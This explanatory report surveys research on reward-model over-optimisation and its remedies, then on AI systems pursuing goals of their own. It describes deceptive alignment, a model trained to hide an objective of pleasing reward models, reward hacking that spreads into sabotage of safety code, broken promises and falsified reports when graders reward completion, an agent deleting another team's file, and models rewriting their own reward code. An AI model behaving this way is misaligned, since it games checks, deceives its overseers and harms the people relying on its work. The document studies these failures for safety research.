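### Using several reward models at once

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree on familiar answers but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this disagreement as a warning that the scores might be unreliable. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

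Suppose four models give answer A a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give answer B a score of 1.5. The variance of A's scores is 4, and with λ at 0.5 the combined scores are:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

One bad model can distort the mean score. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, but it can give a good answer too low a score if one model underrates it.

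The experiments followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main runs, 44-million-parameter reward models. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was up to about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, while the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

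Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before over-optimisation began.

Averaging reward models, like voting among copies of one model, removes independent errors but not shared ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the best policy for the average reward, which still contains any bias the members share.

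*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found shared errors in its experiments. Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Some forms of exploitation still survived in every ensemble because all its members made similar errors. On an unsupervised task, an ensemble can therefore make training more cautious about answers on which its members disagree, but it can't show which member is right or warn of an error they all share.

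### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM, which uses two language models to generate answers whose quality is known without a person reading them. One model is trained on raters' comparisons to give the kind of answer they preferred, and the other is trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, so it gives the kind they rejected.

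The software searches for good answers that score badly by writing them one word at a time. At each step, it chooses from the first model's most likely next words, picking the one that most lowers the learned reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that score well, it does the same with the second model but picks the word that most raises the reward. The search starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently, since these appear to influence its training most. If a new version of an answer makes the reward model rank the pair wrongly, the software adds that pair to the data with the correct ranking. It then trains a new reward model on all the data.

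This enlarged the two training sets by about 10%, whereas an earlier method that recombined existing data had made them eight times as large. The researchers tested the reward models by padding answers with extra words, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting them in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less in the new reward models than in the old ones, though capitals were an exception. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one collection and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, these differences amount to three pairs and nine, which is too few to show that the method reduces accuracy. Policies trained on the new reward models were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, as judged by Google's Gemini.

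REFORM needs no new human labels, but it does need models that reliably produce good and bad answers. The original comparisons supply such models when the errors are new ways of writing familiar answers, such as a misspelt insult, but would not for a task where nobody knows what a good answer looks like. Pathmanathan and Huang don't expect the search to find every error, and they don't claim that the resulting reward model is robust in general.

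### Retraining on outcomes that a program can check

In a long task, a program may be able to check the final result without being able to tell which steps helped. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use the result to keep a reward model for individual steps up to date. The outcome O is 1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. A language model acts as the reward model and judges each step three times, giving S = 1 for a useful step and S = −1 for a bad one. The reward for the step is

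R = O + average of the three values of S

The policy trains on R while the reward model trains on R × S for each of its judgements. Suppose an attempt succeeds and the reward model approves a step twice and rejects it once. R is then 1.33, so each approval earns 1.33 and the rejection earns −1.33. If the attempt had failed, R would have been −0.67, and the rejection would have earned 0.67. Because the average of S lies between −1 and 1, the reward model's judgements can change the size of R but can never give it the opposite sign to the outcome, which the program's check decides.

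The method also rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The table shows the policy's success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, and OSWorld, a set of computer tasks.

| | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | OSWorld, familiar | OSWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | 44.9% | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Fixed reward model | 51.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 19.8% |
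| Reward model updated as well | 55.6% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Tasks rewritten as well | 60.2% | 63.6% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training with the fixed reward model. Updating it added between 0.2 and 4.5 percentage points. Keeping the model fixed hurt performance less here than in Atari, probably because the policy's reward always included the true outcome, which is hard to exploit.

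Wang and colleagues also trained a policy using only the step scores from their finished reward model, and it did better than a policy trained only on outcomes. Training without outcomes could save a lot of work in OSWorld, where people have to write a checking script for each task. However, the reward model had already learned from outcomes from such scripts, so people still had to write them beforehand. The experiment supports training a reward model on tasks that a program can check and then using it on similar tasks without checks. It does not show that the reward model would stay accurate on different kinds of task.

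### Using the policy's internal activations

R2M, which Huang and colleagues introduced alongside their case of the endlessly apologising policy, updates the reward model without new labels or checks by a program. An ordinary reward model reads only the text of an answer, but R2M's also reads the policy's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes that answer. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model as if a person had preferred the highest-scoring one. A second term in the loss spreads the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart. Each update takes little compute because it changes only the layer that reads the activations and the final scoring layer.

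This looks circular, because the reward model supplies its own labels. An overrated answer would often have the highest score in its group, and the update would then raise that score further. The researchers' comparisons help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the activations. The table gives length-corrected win rates for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and win rates for a smaller model that summarised Reddit posts.

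| | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Self-made labels, without activations | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Self-made labels and activations (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-made labels alone slightly improved chat but clearly worsened summaries. Adding the activations improved both. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of the frozen reward model, so the extra layers alone did not explain the improvement. With the real activations, the reward model's accuracy in predicting held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. This is the best measured result for a remedy that needs no new outside judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes another such method, which improves the reward model using groups of the current policy's answers.

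The gain must come from something the models already contain. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's activations for two answers were more alike when people had given both the same verdict, especially in later layers. The policy therefore represents some of the difference between good and bad answers, and R2M gives the reward model access to it. This resembles the earlier finding that a pretrained model can label answers consistently without being shown any labels, and the same limit probably applies. If the policy doesn't represent what makes an answer good on a new task, its activations can't give the reward model that information. If the policy represents what raters would approve of more clearly than what is true, R2M could teach the reward model to follow approval more closely.

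*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* raises the danger of shared blind spots in AI feedback, and the same danger applies to R2M. Such a failure would be hard to detect from the training signals alone, since the reward model's scores would rise and its disagreements with the policy would fall. The tests of R2M could have exposed it because they used held-out preferences and an outside judge. A developer who had neither for a task would have no comparable test.

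## When the trained system pursues a goal of its own

All the remedies so far are meant to make the reward more accurate. A policy can still misbehave after training on an accurate reward, because training only selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

The boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon had the wrong reward, since the game gave it points for circling. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded correctly throughout training but still learned the wrong goal. It earned reward for collecting a coin that always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to run right rather than to collect the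 coin.

Checking how the training reward scores the bad behaviour can often tell these faults apart. A high score means the reward is wrong, and a low score means the policy has learned some other goal. The check is less reliable with a learned reward, because the reward model may also be wrong in the new situation. If it learned from clips in which the coin was always on the right, it too may give a high score for running right. The reward model and the policy would then share the same mistake, and further training on that reward would not correct it.

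### The argument about mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how a policy could acquire a goal of its own. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the designers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the training objective.

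The argument's first premise is that training will sometimes produce models that plan by searching. A model that can plan will cope with situations that a fixed set of responses doesn't cover, and a planning procedure can be more compact than a long list of responses. Training that favours general and compact solutions may therefore favour planning. This premise is the most speculative. The paper has no experiments, and a network can behave as if it were planning without containing anything a researcher would recognise as a search.

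The next premise is that training shapes the mesa-objective only indirectly. It adjusts the network according to how well the behaviour scores, so any objective that leads to high-scoring behaviour can survive. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floors clean in training, so the robot scores well. But if it later gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will. The coin agent supports this premise whether or not that agent searches, so the worry about wrong goals is better supported than the worry about mesa-optimisers in particular.

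A capable searcher with the wrong objective could do more harm than a policy that breaks down in a new situation, because it would still be competent. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to keep its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires the model to care about what happens after the current round of training, to know that it is in training and roughly what the training rewards, and to expect the training to end. A model that meets these conditions has a reason to score well whatever its goal is, so a high reward would be weak evidence of what that goal is.

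### What a learned reward adds

Two-stage training produces a reward model and a policy, and either can learn the wrong thing. A reward model that relies on the wrong feature only outputs misleading scores, but a policy with the wrong goal can take actions to pursue that goal.

A policy trained on a learned reward can also do well by predicting the grader's verdict instead of doing the task. A grader is anything that scores the policy, including a reward model, a judge or a set of tests. Suppose a reward model prefers the better of two answers on 95% of prompts and the worse one on the other 5%. A policy that always gives the better answer gets the higher score 95% of the time. A policy that always gives the answer the reward model prefers gets it 100% of the time, so training favours that policy. With a perfect reward model, the two policies would score the same and training would favour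 neither. Correcting the reward model therefore removes the incentive to model the grader, but it doesn't necessarily change a policy that already does so.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents the hypothesis that policies move towards this gradually, first exaggerating surface features such as length and later learning to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Even the policy that deceived its reasoning judges may not have had a model of them.

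### A model trained to please reward models

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model with this kind of goal. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as research findings, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to keep its objective secret.

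The model also exploited the other five biases, which it had encountered only in the documents. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, so the model had most likely learned a general rule, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Four teams who didn't know how it had been trained then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

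The experiment shows that a model that has read about graders, and is rewarded for acting on some of that knowledge, can generalise to acting on the rest. The same conditions could arise for real models, since their pretraining text includes research on the flaws of real reward models. But Anthropic's researchers set out to create this goal, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF would produce it.

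### Measuring whether a policy follows its grader

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study whether ordinary training produces something similar. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

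Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and may not believe that a preference stated in the prompt is real. GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties prefer. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour.

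Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that graders reward a certain coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers in style f, the measure is

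gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where logit R = log[R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when R is close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable, with no safety training. The preferences were about three harmless choices of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. To cover every pair of parties, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

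The average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run against all three other parties. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so later checkpoints were probably not just better at remembering the documents. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main task sets.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

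| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave the same pattern. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had learned anything from the documents. So the belief that graders reward finishing didn't make it less honest, and only the belief that they reward honesty changed its behaviour. One possible reason is that it already expected graders to reward finished tasks.

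These results concern the models' behaviour, not how much they reason about graders. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. However, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), an earlier study of the same run, found that such reasoning became more common as training went on.

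Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained, each to please a particular party. On short Python problems, it identified the right party in every case. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had leaned that way too, so a change in this lean is more informative than its absolute size. The method also worked on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that could be passed by editing the tests. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

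This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. None of these experiments measured the effect of training a policy on a reward model fitted to human preferences. The style documents described automatic graders for code, and Redwood's models trained on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works.

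Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation must therefore have helped the model earn reward, though that doesn't mean reward is its goal.

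### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is produced. A model can do this without being a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped but never reasons about reward. The concern is that rewarding such habits in training may also change how a model behaves elsewhere.

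MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic used in training and knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made it look as if every test had passed. A program supplied the reward, so the cheating did not exploit a flaw in a learned reward.

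The model's scores on all six measures of misalignment began to rise at about the time it learned to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It had received no reward for these behaviours. The researchers also ran a comparison on the same tasks in which they discouraged cheating, which helps to rule out coding practice as the cause.

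The researchers used a learned reward only afterwards, when they tried to repair the model with RLHF. After training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Training on more varied prompts worked better.

In another remedy, inoculation prompting, the researchers left the reward unchanged but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its misalignment in other settings was 75% to 90% lower. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) qualify this result in *Conditional misalignment*, warning that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

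How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models readily generalised cheating from some problems to others, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so much less. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on fairly harmless cheating led to cheating that required serious harm and evading oversight, although the models' awareness of being tested may have contributed.

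Cheating can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Since the agents' weights didn't change, this is imitation or a change in what the agents took to be acceptable, rather than a new goal acquired through reward.

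### How often current models cheat

Some of the newest models cheat very little, but only those from certain developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's models from the same month cheated more often, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least.

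The contrast with earlier results is still large. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much any developer has improved.

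A low rate of cheating also doesn't contradict the findings about reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, whereas Gray Swan tested finished products. Its benchmark includes behaviour unrelated to a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. More importantly, a reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would not cheat, so it could score as well on this benchmark as a model that cared about the task.

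Good results are harder to interpret when a model is aware that it is being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, often remarked that it was being evaluated, and that Apollo Research thought this made its own tests much less informative. Developers could learn more from a low cheating rate by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to the finished models and checking whether the rate stays low when the models believe that graders reward cheating.

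### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the idea that training on reward tends to produce a system that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is part of the process that changes a network, and that the network has no particular reason to adopt it as a goal. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, a relative of PPO, shows why. After each answer y to a prompt x, it changes the policy's parameters by

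step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(y | x)

The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the answer. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. If a robot picks up litter because it has recognised litter, a reward strengthens the link between seeing litter and picking it up, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

Turner also considers an agent that could seize control of its own reward, for example by pressing a button. Training can reinforce button-pressing only if the agent tries it. An agent that already cares about clearing litter, and understands that pressing the button would change what it cares about, has a reason not to press it. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons, even though they know the drugs would be rewarding. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to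 value reward primarily and for its own sake.

The experiments support Turner's account of the mechanism. The coin agent learned to run right because running right had preceded the reward. Inoculation prompting is stronger evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the models that cheating was acceptable left the tasks, the rewards and the cheating nearly the same, but the models behaved very differently afterwards. If reward became the goal, the instruction should have made little difference. The sabotage also fits Turner's view better than the opposing one, because sabotaging safety research earned no reward.

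Turner's prediction holds up less well. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke a promise depending largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. His own mechanism can explain this. A language model, unlike a litter-picking robot, has trained on text about graders and reward before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and that reasoning leads to higher scores, the update will strengthen it along with everything else that produced the answer. Reward can therefore reinforce reward-seeking, which should be more common in models that already reason about graders.

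Even so, Højmark and colleagues did not show that any model values reward for its own sake. Their definition deliberately covers both a model that wants the grader's approval as an end and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Their measure also compares only the parties named in the documents, so something else could influence the model more than any of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a policy might care about passing tests whether or not anyone records the result.

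Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the literal claim in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training on milder exploits can therefore lead to tampering with the reward itself. But a model whose main goal was reward would presumably have tampered far more often, unless it failed to notice the opportunity or expected to be caught.
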